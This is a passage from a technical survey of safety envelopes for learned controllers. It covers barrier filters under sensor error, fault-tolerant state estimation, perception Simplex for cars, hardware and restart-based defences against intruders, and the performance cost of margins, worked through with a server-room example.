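If the thermometer is never wrong by more than 1 °C, engineers can keep the room safe by lowering every threshold by 1 °C. The fixed Simplex threshold for 5-minute checks falls from 22.5 to 21.5 °C, and the barrier filter holds the reading at 26 °C. This reduces the usable range by 1 °C, even when the thermometer is accurate. If the thermometer's error has no limit, no margin is large enough to keep the room safe.

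In most plants the right margin is harder to find, because a wrong state also gives the filter the wrong equations. Dean and colleagues tighten the barrier condition to allow for this. Let x̂ be the estimated state and ε the largest possible distance between x̂ and the true state. The filter then requires

∇h·f(x̂) + ∇h·g(x̂)u ≥ −αh(x̂) + ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖).

The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how fast ∇h·f, αh and ∇h·g can change from one state to a neighbouring one. With ε = 0 this is the ordinary barrier condition. In the server room only αh depends on the temperature, so L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ = α. For ε = 1 °C and a reading R, the condition becomes

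u ≥ [0.5 − α(26 − R)] / 0.7,

which is the old filter with its limit lowered by 1 °C.

The term L₃‖u‖ matters in plants where the effect of a command depends on the state. A strong command then needs a larger margin than a gentle one, because its effect is less certain. The term also makes the optimisation slightly harder, since the constraint is no longer linear in u, but the problem remains convex.

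Dean and colleagues also derive how much error a barrier can tolerate. Some command meets the tightened condition if

ε < max{ ‖∇h·g‖ / L₃ , (∇h·f + αh) / (L₁ + L₂) }.

If ε is below the first fraction, the computer can determine which direction to push even if the state it uses is wrong. If ε is below the second, the plant is safe without any command. The formula allows commands of any size, so a plant with weak actuators may tolerate only a smaller ε.

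Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. When the measured tilt had a constant error of 0.2 (about 11 degrees, if the unit is radians), the Segway left its safe set under an ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the tightened one. The outcome was the same in another test, where a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the tilt from a camera. The estimate's largest error under the tightened filter was 0.201, just over the assumed 0.2, and they had estimated the L constants by sampling a grid of states. The run therefore supports the method but is not an exact instance of the theorem. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) later combined the condition with backup manoeuvres and tested it on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

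The difficulty is finding ε. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that analyses of machine learning usually concern the average error, whereas the proof needs a limit that holds at every state. In their simplified model, the error at a given state is at most

Lγ + σ/√N,

where N is the number of training examples within a distance γ, L measures how much those neighbours can mislead, and σ reflects noise in the labels. Halving the second term takes four times as many examples, so engineers should collect most of their images in states where the filter tolerates the least error.

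*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) still assumes a known bound on the estimation error, which engineers might get from the properties of the estimator or from verification tools. For an ordinary thermometer, the bound depends on maintenance. Bulusu's survey of faults in computer-controlled machines, *SoK* (2025), warns that slow drift may go unnoticed until the controller saturates or the plant starts to oscillate. A thermometer that drifts by up to 0.1 °C a month needs a margin of 1.2 °C if technicians calibrate it once a year.

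*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a stricter barrier condition preserves safety under small estimation errors without a separate correction for each error. Larger tuning values make the filter more cautious and strengthen the guarantee, but excessive values make its commands fluctuate sharply in response to tiny changes in the state estimate.

### Outvoting faulty sensors

Extra sensors can protect against errors of any size, as long as few enough of the sensors are faulty. Three thermometers in the server room might read 19.0, 26.8 and 27.0 °C. If the first one is broken, their average, 24.3 °C, is badly wrong, but their median, 26.8 °C, is not. With at most one faulty thermometer, the median stays within the range of the working thermometers' readings. If two are faulty, both can err in the same direction, and the median is then wrong too.

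Secure state estimation extends this idea to plants with many variables and different kinds of sensor. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study a linear plant whose sensors give readings

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t).

The matrix C describes what each sensor measures, and e is the error. At most s sensors have errors. The set of affected sensors is unknown but does not change over time. Their errors can take any value, so the model covers both broken sensors and sensors that someone has tampered with.

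In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) state that when at most s sensors are faulty, the readings determine the state uniquely if and only if the plant stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed. To see why the number is 2s, suppose two different states both fit the readings, each on the assumption that some set of at most s sensors is faulty. The two sets together contain at most 2s sensors. The remaining sensors are sound on both assumptions, so their readings fit both states, which is impossible if those sensors are enough to determine the state.

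With three thermometers and s = 1, removing any two leaves one, which is enough. With two, removing both leaves none, so if they read 24 and 26 °C, no calculation can show which is right.

The number of faulty sensors must always be less than half the total, and Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear plants can tolerate faults up to this limit. Real machines are often exceptions. Tan and colleagues give the example of a vehicle on a flat surface with eight sensors, two for each of its two position coordinates and two for each of its two speeds. A typical plant with eight sensors could tolerate three faulty ones, but this vehicle cannot tolerate even one faulty position sensor, because without the pair that measures a coordinate, that coordinate cannot be calculated from the vehicle's speed. Speed can be calculated from successive positions, so Tan and colleagues' method can guarantee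 a speed limit in advance, whichever single sensor fails, but not a limit on position.

A local controller can sometimes remove this weakness. Fawzi and colleagues consider a plant in which a local control loop has trustworthy wired sensors, while a distant supervisor receives readings over a vulnerable network. They prove that engineers can nearly always choose a local controller that lets the supervisor tolerate the maximum number of faulty readings, with little loss of freedom in choosing how the plant behaves. For example, if the vehicle's local controller steered it towards a fixed point, its speed would depend on its position, and the supervisor could work out both from speed readings over time.

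When the readings fit several states, a filter can still protect the plant by meeting the barrier condition for all of them. Tan and colleagues' filter searches for the command closest to the learned controller's that is safe for every plausible state. If two thermometers read 24 and 26 °C, the server room would get the cooling that 26 °C requires. If there is only one thermometer and it might be faulty, every temperature is plausible and the reading gives the filter no usable information. In plants with several limits, the plausible states may require incompatible commands, so the guarantee holds only while some command meets the barrier condition for all of them.

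Finding the plausible states is slow because the computer tries every set of sensors that could be faulty. There are 56 ways to choose three sensors out of eight, but about 2.1 million ways to choose five out of the 50 measurements that Luo and colleagues' controller read. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not scale to large systems, and *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) addresses the amount of computation required.

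Fawzi and colleagues' shortcut is to find the state that minimises the total size of the errors, rather than the smallest set of faulty sensors that explains the readings. This is a convex problem, and for three thermometers its solution is the median. In the example, the errors add up to 7.8 + 0 + 0.2 = 8.0 °C at the median of 26.8 °C, compared with 10.5 °C at the average. The shortcut never tolerates more faulty sensors than the full search, and in some plants it tolerates fewer.

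All these results depend on s. Three thermometers in the same stream of cold air can all read too low, and then their median is also too low.

### Discarding estimates that disagree

A filter that has to satisfy every plausible state can be brought to a halt by one absurd reading. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults*, describe a way to rule some states out. Engineers first list the possible fault patterns, each a set of sensors that could fail together. The computer then proceeds as follows:

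1. It runs one estimator for each pattern, leaving out the sensors in that pattern. Whichever pattern has occurred, one of the estimators uses only sound sensors.
2. It looks for a command that meets the barrier condition for every estimate, and uses it if there is one.
3. If there is none, it looks for pairs of estimates that differ by at least a tolerance d. For each pair it consults another estimator, which leaves out the sensors in both patterns, and discards any estimate that differs from this one by d/2 or more.
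4. If the remaining estimates still conflict, it discards the ones that fit their own sensors worst until a command exists.

Suppose thermometers A, B and C read 26.8, 27.0 and 40.0 °C, and at most one is faulty. Leaving out one thermometer and averaging the other two gives 33.5 °C without A, 33.4 °C without B and 26.9 °C without C. With α = 0.1, the barrier condition at 33.5 °C requires more than full cooling, so no command satisfies the condition for all three estimates. The computer compares the estimates without A and without C, which differ by 6.6 °C. Leaving out both thermometers leaves B's reading of 27.0 °C. With d = 1 °C, this rules out 33.5 °C and keeps 26.9 °C. Comparing the estimates without B and without C rules out 33.4 °C in the same way, and the filter then requires 70 per cent cooling.

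The correct estimate normally survives because it and its comparison estimates use only fault-free sensors and differ only by noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe with a chosen probability if the noise is small enough and agreeing estimates always leave a usable command. Ten patterns need 55 estimators, far fewer than a search through all combinations of sensors would need, but engineers have to identify the right patterns in advance. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (2022) also removes conflicting sensors before applying a barrier.

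The barrier in the 2024 design is a neural network. In tests on a mobile robot avoiding obstacles and a spacecraft approaching another spacecraft, it kept both systems safe under sensor faults that caused earlier neural barriers to fail. As with any learned barrier, engineers still have to verify the network before the proof applies.

### When a neural network does the measuring

A self-driving car has no sensor that directly measures the positions of obstacles, so a neural network infers them from camera images and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. If the network misses a parked truck, the truck is absent from the state, and even a perfect barrier filter will let the car drive into it.

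*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In each, the automated system missed or ignored an obstacle: a truck in two of the crashes, a pedestrian in another and a roadside crash cushion in the fourth. The system ignored the pedestrian because it kept reclassifying what it detected.

The design applies Simplex to perception. The learned software drives the car, while a simple geometric program looks for obstacles in the LiDAR data. This program only has to find how far away an obstacle is, within a known error, and which line on the road the car must not cross. It doesn't identify objects. If it finds an obstacle that the learned software has missed and that the car could hit before stopping, the car brakes hard.

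The program works upwards through each vertical column of laser points and computes the slope between neighbouring points. Level ground has almost no slope, so a sudden change of more than 10 degrees marks the start of an obstacle. The beams spread out with distance, which means that a low obstacle far away can lie between two of them. By working through this geometry, Bansal and colleagues proved that the program detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

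y ≥ ax + b,

where a and b depend on the sensor. No comparable proof exists for the neural network.

The detection distance leads to a speed limit. If D is the distance available for stopping, a is now the car's deceleration and L is the longest delay before it brakes, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues get a maximum speed of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. This implies a D of about 21 metres, although the simulated LiDAR had a range of 100 metres. The delay covers only computation because they assume that data are always fresh. If the car acted on a scan half a second old, the same formula would allow only 14.4 metres per second.

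Bad weather also lowers the safe speed by shortening the LiDAR's range. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the range to a tenth of normal and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The safe speed falls to about 12 metres per second at a range of 10 metres, and to about 3.6 metres per second at 1 metre. The car therefore needs a measure of its LiDAR's current range, which they leave to other methods.

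They checked the program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. An automatic comparison matched the program's output to 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found no real misses. They attributed 153 to labels that were too large or out of place, and 10 to a single vehicle that the program had split into several pieces. A program that missed one obstacle in 2,500 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of missing none in 7,565 independent cases. Many of these cases are the same objects in successive frames, so the result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

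In 2,400 simulated runs, a car started 10 to 100 metres from a stationary vehicle, travelling at 5 to 40 metres per second. In a third of the runs, the researchers introduced missed detections into the list of objects the driving software sent to the safety layer. With these missed detections, the outcomes at starting speeds below 17.71 metres per second matched those of a car that braked from the first moment, the best any safety system could do. At higher speeds, the car collided more often than in this ideal case.

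The guarantee assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away, that surfaces return the laser light, and that nobody deliberately interferes with the LiDAR. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. The later steps, which filter out noise and group points into objects, are supported only by testing.

### Letting the safety layer use a learned lane detector

Perception Simplex brakes for obstacles it could safely pass, because the geometric program has no information about where the lanes are. The car's neural network detects lanes, but safety standards forbid a verified safety layer from relying on unverified learned outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* proposes an exception for outputs that are independent of the function being monitored. Lane detection qualifies if it neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on its results.

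If only the obstacle detector fails, the lane information is still correct, so the safety layer still catches the missed obstacle. The safety layer can't rely on an output that feeds into the obstacle detector, because a single fault could then cause errors in both.

The exception does add risk when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to a dangerous command, f₂ the same probability for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of a dangerous command is then

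- f₁ under Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) under Synergistic Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) without a safety layer.

With f₁ = 0.2 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5, for example, these are 20, 40 and 60 per cent.

*Synergistic Simplex* treats this double failure as outside the guarantee of either design, since a car with a wrong lane estimate is in danger anyway. That is fair for lane errors in general, but the two failures may often coincide because both detectors use the same camera and LiDAR data. Glare, for example, could hide a lane marking and a parked car at once. Perception Simplex would still brake for the parked car if the LiDAR detected it, whereas the new design might wrongly locate it in the next lane and only ease off the throttle. The paper also assumes that all sensors work correctly.

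The benefit showed in simulations with ten runs per case. When the network missed an obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned driver crashed every time, and both safety designs stopped the car every time. When the missed obstacle was close by in the next lane, the car never crashed, but it finished its route in only one run out of ten with Perception Simplex, compared with seven when the design also used lane information.

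A second link, in the other direction, lets the safety layer report the missed obstacle to the driving software, which can then try to steer around it before braking. In a separate simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way. The learned driver in the first set of tests could not accept this information, so the researchers never tested the two links together.

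## Whether the envelope survives an attack on the computer it runs on

Even with accurate sensors, a safety envelope works only if its own software runs as designed. Many early versions of Simplex ran the complex controller, the fallback and the decision module as separate programs on one computer. The safety proof holds for any command the complex controller proposes, but only if the controller can do nothing except propose commands. An intruder with administrator rights on that computer could also stop the fallback or alter the decision module, and the proof covers neither case.

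Designs that cope with software crashes do not protect against an intruder. Abdi and colleagues, in their restart-based scheme, and Jagtap and colleagues, in the nonlinear version, assume that a fault may stop the fallback or the decision module from producing output but never changes its logic. That is reasonable for accidents but not for an intruder, who chooses what to change. Spare computers have a similar weakness. Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* that one attacker can cause the same failure in several components at once, which backups designed for random faults cannot handle.

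*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes how the Stuxnet worm reprogrammed the controllers of industrial motors and hid the changes from the operators. Until then, engineers had long considered industrial controllers safe from attack because few had internet connections and many used special hardware.

### Which parts an intruder may control

| What the intruder controls | Design that still protects the plant | What the intruder must not be able to change |
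|---|---|---|
| The learned controller only | Any Simplex design | The operating system, decision module and fallback |
| The cloud software or its network link | Checks of each command on site | The on-site system and its limits |
| A learned controller inside a container | Container isolation with a fallback outside | The host operating system and the container software |
| The operating system of the learned controller's computer | System-Level Simplex or S3A | A separate board with the decision module and fallback |
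| All running software, including the decision module and fallback | Timed restarts | A hardware timer and a read-only copy of the software |

A fixed Simplex threshold, such as 22.5 °C in the server room, already allows for the worst possible command, so it does not need to change if an intruder attacks only the learned controller. The higher threshold of 24.6 °C is less robust because it relies on the on-site system to enforce at least 60 per cent cooling. If the intruder also removed that minimum, the room could warm by 2.5 °C before the next check and another 2.0 °C during the changeover, reaching 29.1 °C.

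### A separate board for the decision module

Stanley Bak, Lui Sha and others introduced System-Level Simplex in 2009. It moves the decision module and the fallback to dedicated hardware, such as an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. The learned controller stays on a computer with an ordinary operating system. An intruder who takes over that computer can send any command, but the dedicated hardware checks each one before it reaches the plant. This works only if the hardware reads the sensors itself and has the only connection to the actuators.

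Using a separate core of the same processor is usually not enough. Jagtap and colleagues explain that the cores of most commercial chips share a lot of hardware, so a fault in a core with the highest privileges can disrupt the power and clock settings of the whole chip. They conclude that full isolation requires two boards. A second board also lets the fallback keep running while the main computer crashes or restarts.

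Black-Box Simplex could put less on the protected board, because its proof makes no assumptions about the fallback. Only the decision module and its stored plan would need protection. However, that module is harder to verify than a classical decision module and may need a faster chip.

### Watching how long the software runs

A decision module that checks only the plant's state cannot detect an intruder until the plant starts to behave badly. The Secure System Simplex Architecture, or S3A, also checks the behaviour of the main computer. Control programs in critical equipment are usually simple and take almost the same time in every cycle, so extra code noticeably changes their timing.

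In the prototype by Mohan and colleagues, the main computer sent the FPGA a message at the start and end of each run of the control program, and more messages while it was idle. The FPGA measured the gaps between messages, and the fallback controller took over if a gap was too long or too short. Monitoring the idle time made it harder for an intruder to run extra code between control cycles.

The S3A paper's experiment used an inverted pendulum with 50 control cycles per second. The control program normally took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds, and the FPGA accepted anything from 4.6 to 5.7, so it detected an overrun within 5.7 microseconds. (The 0.6 microseconds in the paper's abstract is the smallest change in timing that the system can catch, not its detection delay.) By comparison, when full motor voltage was applied in the direction that would topple the pendulum fastest, a decision module that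 checked only the pendulum's state took five cycles to react. That is 100 milliseconds at this rate, although one of the paper's tables gives 10.

The simulated attack was only a loop of extra arithmetic. To keep the timing steady, the researchers disabled interrupts while the control program ran and turned off a neighbouring processor core. Some cycles still took much longer than usual because other devices were using the same data connection. On ordinary hardware, such delays could trigger needless switches to the fallback.

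Timing checks work better for some learned controllers than for others. A neural network of fixed size does nearly the same arithmetic every time, but a search through a varying number of candidate commands, like the one Luo and colleagues used to cool buildings, can take a different amount of time on each run. Mohan and colleagues also assume that trusted engineers update the software rarely and never remotely, which does not fit a controller that retrains every day.

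The fast alarm shows how long a program ran but not whether its commands were safe, so the guarantee still depends on checking the plant's state. The alarm therefore does not justify a higher temperature threshold in the server room. Mohan and colleagues also keep the state check as the final safeguard.

### Containers and virtual machines on a drone

A small drone may not have the space or power for a second computer. The complex controller can instead run in a container, which gives a program access only to selected files, devices and processes. A virtual machine separates programs more thoroughly because it runs its own operating system on a simulated computer, while containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system.

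Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, used containers on a quadcopter controlled by a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The complex controller ran in a container, while the fallback and a security monitor ran directly on the host. The design protects against denial of service, in which hostile code uses so much of a shared resource that other programs cannot do their work. It has three defences:

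- The container may use only one of the four processor cores and cannot raise its own priority.
- A tool called MemGuard limits how fast each core can access memory.
- The container has no direct access to sensors or motors. It exchanges data with the host over an internal network that limits the rate of messages.

The security monitor switches to the fallback if commands stop arriving or if the drone's orientation is too far from its target. Chen and colleagues tested the system in indoor flights. When a program in the container overloaded the memory, the drone crashed without MemGuard, but with it the drone wobbled briefly and then steadied. When a program flooded the host with messages, the drone flew in widening circles until the monitor switched to the fallback, which stabilised it. The monitor also switched in time when the complex controller was shut down in mid-flight. Chen and colleagues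 show only one flight for each case.

The container used almost no extra processing time, whereas a virtual machine used about 16 per cent of the processor's capacity. A typical virtual machine would probably use less, because the one tested imitated a different processor in software.

Chen and colleagues assume that an intruder cannot escape from the container and that the host operating system is reliable, and these assumptions are the design's weak point. They recommend a formally verified operating system for the host but used Linux, because no available autopilot hardware worked with a verified one. A flaw in the shared kernel could therefore expose the fallback to an intruder. A virtual machine would reduce this risk, but the fallback would still depend on the software that separates the machines and on the shared chip. The flights are good evidence that the design protects against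 overload, but much weaker evidence that it protects against an intruder who attacks the operating system.

### Restarting from a clean copy

Restart-based designs do not need to detect the intruder. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, combine two observations. Reloading clean software removes malicious code, at least for a while, and a physical plant takes time to become unsafe even when an intruder has full control. Their computer repeats this cycle:

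1. It restarts and loads its software from read-only memory. All outside connections stay off, except those to the sensors and actuators.
2. The fallback controls the plant while another program calculates how long the plant could withstand the worst possible commands.
3. The program sends a restart time to a separate hardware timer, which accepts only one setting per cycle.
4. The computer turns its connections back on, and the main controller takes over.
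5. When the time is up, the timer restarts the computer, whatever software is running.

The secure execution interval is the period before the connections come back on. If the plant is so close to a limit that no restart time is safe, the interval continues while the fallback moves the plant away. *Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (2017) illustrates the cycle with a drone that an intruder steers towards a forbidden zone. The timer restarts the computer before the drone gets there.

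Suppose the restart begins after a time δ and the reboot takes a time r. Abdi and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe if three conditions hold:

- No sequence of commands can take the plant outside its limits within the time δ + r.
- From every state it could be in by then, the fallback can keep it within its limits for a chosen recovery period.
- At the end of that period, the plant is in the region where the fallback is already proved safe.

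Any violation would have to happen before the reboot ends, during the recovery period, or after that period. The first two conditions each rule out one of the first two cases, and the third condition, together with the fallback's own proof, rules out the last.

### A restart time for the server room

Suppose that the server room's computer takes 3 minutes to reboot. The cooling equipment holds its last command in the meantime, and in the worst case an intruder has set it to zero. The 4-minute changeover to the fallback follows, also without cooling. The room warms by

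3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.5 °C,

so the restart must begin at or below 27 − 3.5 = 23.5 °C.

The timer has no thermometer, so it cannot wait for the room to reach 23.5 °C. The computer has to set the time in advance, on the assumption that an intruder will turn the cooling off as soon as the connections are back. If the room is then at temperature T, the condition is T + 0.5δ ≤ 23.5, or

δ ≤ 47 − 2T minutes.

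The restart must begin within 7 minutes at 20 °C and within 3 minutes at 22 °C. At 23.5 °C the learned controller cannot have control.

If an attack began with the room at 20 °C, the temperature would reach 23.5 °C when the restart began, 25 °C after the reboot and 27 °C after the changeover. The fallback cools the room by only 0.2 °C per minute, so returning to 20 °C would take another 35 minutes. The main controller's software would therefore be in charge for 7 minutes of each 49-minute cycle.

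Even without an attack, the restarts leave a learned controller that holds the room at a steady 20 °C in charge for only 7 minutes out of 24. The temperature stays at 20 °C during the reboot but rises to 22 °C during the changeover, and the fallback needs 10 minutes to bring it back down. With a 10-second reboot and no changeover, the learned controller could run for almost 14 minutes at a time and lose only seconds between runs. Restarting is therefore practical only if the fallback can start cooling immediately.

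### A helicopter and a warehouse

Tests by Abdi and colleagues show that the time lost to restarts depends on the plant. One plant they tested was a real laboratory helicopter with three degrees of freedom, whose computer took 390 milliseconds to reboot. From the safest states they examined, the computer could run for up to 1.23 seconds before a restart. The main controller was available 64.3 per cent of the time on average.

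In the hardest test, the simulated attack turned off the helicopter's fans immediately after every secure interval. The helicopter never hit the surface below it, but it made no progress on its planned path. It also stayed safe in two milder tests, one that stopped the main controller and one that replaced sensor readings inside the software.

The second plant was a simulated warehouse that had to stay between 20 and 30 °C. Its temperature changed so slowly that the computer could sometimes run for 6,235 seconds (about 104 minutes) between restarts. With an assumed reboot time of 10 seconds, the main controller was available 99.9 per cent of the time. In one test, the warehouse started at 25 °C, with 45 °C outside, and the attack turned on both heaters. The computer restarted before the temperature passed 30 °C, and the fallback controller then cooled the warehouse.

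These availability figures count all the time the main controller's software is in charge, whether or not an intruder has taken it over. They also give more weight to the states where Abdi and colleagues expected each plant to spend most of its time.

Calculating the restart time during operation takes computing power. *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets* (Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2018) instead uses the fallback's Lyapunov function to derive two time limits at the design stage. The first limits how long the main software may run before a refresh, and the second bounds how long the fallback may then need to return the plant to a safe state. *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* (2018) extends the method to plants that follow changing targets. Because an intruder on the communication link could send false targets, the design authenticates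 targets before using them. The paper tests the design on a simulated drone.

### Vulnerabilities that survive a restart

The clean copy has the same vulnerabilities as the software it replaces, so the intruder can come back. Abdi and colleagues accept this, but their safety guarantee still holds because the restart time already allows for an intruder who takes over as soon as the connections are on. The intruder can still disrupt the plant's normal work, as the stranded helicopter showed. Romagnoli and colleagues also guarantee safety under attack, but they promise successful missions only if the attacks are not persistent.

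After each restart, Abdi and colleagues' software changes the order in which it creates and runs its tasks to make repeat attacks harder. This gives engineers more time, but they still have to find the vulnerability and update the read-only copy to remove it.

Some plants move too fast for a guaranteed restart time to be practical. Restarting them at fixed intervals may still reduce the risk. If an attacker has a probability p of causing damage within one interval, and the intervals are independent, the probability after k intervals is

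1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the chance of damage in each interval between restarts is 1 per cent and the computer restarts every 20 minutes, the chance of damage within a day is 51 per cent. Fixed restarts help most when an attack usually takes much longer than one interval. Abdi and colleagues give an example in which restarts make damage more likely for part of the time, because many successful attacks do their damage soon after a restart and each restart gives the attacker another such period.

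Other designs restart or restore the software without a secure interval. YOLO ("You Only Live Once") restarts the controller often, for instance every 100 milliseconds, and varies the software each time. BFT++ uses several controllers built differently, so that an attempted intrusion crashes at least one of them. A backup receives the same inputs after a delay. Bulusu explains that the crash reveals the harmful input before the backup has processed it, so the system can discard that input and recover from the backup.

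Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*, compared these methods on a simulated car following another car. The controller acted every 0.1 seconds, and the attacker took over whenever the design allowed it. Each method kept the required distance, but they differed in how long a clean controller was in charge:

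| Design | Steps under attack | Steps restarting or restoring | Steps under a clean controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFT++ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Restart after a crash | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Timed restart with a secure interval | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| YOLO | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The ranking depends partly on the assumed recovery times, which were half a second for a restart under YOLO and a tenth of a second in the other two restart designs. BFT++ did best, but it needs several different controllers and works only if intrusions reliably cause a crash.

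### Whether trusted hardware is a fair assumption

Al Maruf and colleagues judge Simplex and S3A unsuitable for systems under cyberattack, while Mohan and colleagues say that S3A protects the plant even from an intruder with administrator rights. They disagree about whether an intruder can reach the fallback. Al Maruf and colleagues object that an attack may cause all the controllers to fail together. This objection is strong against a fallback on the same computer as the main controller, but weaker against one on a separate board with a small program that nobody can change remotely. The case study by Al Maruf and colleagues does not resolve the disagreement, because they tested Simplex with random faults and no attacker.

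Restart-based designs also rely on trusted hardware, but a timer that accepts one number per cycle is much easier to protect than a board that runs a decision module and a fallback. The read-only copy, the sensors and the actuators must be trustworthy as well.

The trusted board must itself be secured against attack. Mohan and colleagues argue that it is easier to secure because it only has to keep the plant safe, so its program can stay small and seldom needs to change. Engineers could build that program into a chip that nobody can reprogram. The program must also match the design that engineers proved safe, and Bulusu finds that few methods connect a verified model all the way to the compiled program on real hardware.

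The cost of extra hardware matters most for small, cheap devices. Jagtap and colleagues recommend their single-computer restart design for internet-connected devices because it avoids the extra hardware of System-Level Simplex, but it protects only against faults. The timer in the helicopter experiment was a simple microcontroller. In a large cooling plant, a second computer would cost little compared with the chillers, and the on-site system that checks cloud commands is already separate from the learned controller. That separation protects the plant from a compromised cloud service, but not from an intruder in the on-site system.

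### Protecting the limits and the path to the actuators

If an attacker changed the server room's limit from 27 to 37 °C, the decision module would work as designed but could still let the room overheat. Storing the limits in read-only memory prevents this, and a restart restores the original limits along with the software. But operators sometimes need to change limits, as Luo and colleagues did when theirs proved too strict. One solution would be to accept stricter limits over the network but require a physical switch on site for looser ones.

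A limit missing from the envelope is just as serious. Stuxnet ran motors at frequencies as high as 1,410 hertz and as low as 2 hertz, outside their normal range of 807 to 1,210 hertz. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that Simplex would have let these commands through if its decision module had not been checking motor frequency.

The decision module can block a command only if the command has to pass through it. Mohan and colleagues had to rewire their pendulum so that its sensors and motor connected to the FPGA, and they concede that their architecture cannot protect a plant that cannot be rewired this way. In Zhan and colleagues' data centre, the learned controller wrote directly to the cooling units, so a separate monitor could have raised an alarm but not stopped a command.

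Shared networks create a similar problem, because several devices can send commands to the same actuator. Restarting one computer does not remove an attacker from the others. Bulusu notes that the CAN bus, the network that connects components in many cars, does not authenticate messages. A direct wire from the trusted board to the actuator avoids the problem. Where that is impractical, a monitor can identify the sending device by differences in its clock or electrical signal.

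Bulusu's December 2025 survey describes Simplex as influential but narrow, because it protects the controller and its low-level software but does not defend against falsified sensor data or disrupted timing. Many of the systems Bulusu compares can detect a problem, but few can correct it automatically. Many industrial controllers still lack basic authentication or integrity checks, because their operators cannot easily replace old equipment without interrupting production.

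## What the envelope costs in performance and when control returns

A safety envelope reduces performance whenever it stops a learned controller from doing something that would have been safe. Engineers call an envelope conservative if it does this often. Conservatism matters because a learned controller usually saves energy or time by operating closer to the limits than conventional controls do, and the envelope's margins keep it away from those limits.

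### How the margins add up

The fixed threshold of 22.5 °C for the server room assumed an exact model and perfect readings. Suppose instead that the uncooled room may warm by up to 0.6 °C per minute, that readings may be two minutes old, and that the thermometer may read 1 °C low. With checks every 5 minutes, the module must allow for 3.0 °C of warming between checks, 2.4 °C during the changeover, 1.2 °C for the old reading and 1.0 °C for the thermometer. The threshold becomes

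27 − 3.0 − 2.4 − 1.2 − 1.0 = 19.4 °C.

If the conventional controls already hold the room at 20 °C, the learned controller cannot hold the same temperature without triggering a switch. Each margin is reasonable, but their total covers the case where everything goes wrong at once. Dropping any one of them would end the guarantee, so engineers do better to reduce the problems that make the margins necessary. Checking every minute would recover 2.4 °C, more than a perfect thermometer would.

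*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* measured how much speed was lost when a simulated delivery robot had to stay within a metre of its path. On a square track, the fallback averaged 0.490 metres per second and the learned controller alone averaged 0.730. The two combined under Simplex averaged 0.492, so enforcing the envelope removed 99 per cent of the learned controller's speed advantage. On a gently curving track, where the fallback was hardly needed, the combination was almost exactly as fast as the learned controller.

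Some of the lost speed was unsafe, because the learned controller alone strayed up to 1.375 metres from the square track. But another conventional controller, running without an envelope, averaged 0.949 metres per second on the same track and stayed within 0.734 metres of it. Much of the loss therefore came from the fallback, which could drive no faster than 0.5 metres per second and kept control for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch. In that time it covered about 6 metres of a straight only 7.5 or 10 metres long, so the next corner was close when the learned controller regained control.

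Margins that look wasteful can still be necessary. The analysis predicted that the robot would stay within 0.681 metres of its path under the fallback controller, which seemed to leave a third of the permitted distance unused. With a poorly trained network as the main controller, the robot strayed 0.936 metres from the path, because the track's sharp corners were worse than anything in the analysis.

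### Separate thresholds for leaving and returning

Switching too late breaks a limit, and switching too often also does harm. Suppose the module returns control to the learned controller as soon as the fallback has cooled the server room to 22.5 °C, and the learned controller always proposes u = 0.6. Five minutes later the module reads 22.9 °C and switches again. The room warms to 24.9 °C during the changeover and needs 12 minutes of full cooling to get back to 22.5 °C. The learned controller runs for only 5 minutes out of every 21, and there are 69 changeovers a day.

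As with uncertainty gates, a stricter threshold for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away reduces this alternation. If control returns only at 20.5 °C, the learned controller runs for 30 minutes before the next switch, and the changeover and recovery take 26 minutes. The learned controller is then in charge more than half the time, with 26 changeovers a day. The gap between the thresholds, called hysteresis, does not weaken the guarantee, because the module resumes its normal checks as soon as the learned controller regains control.

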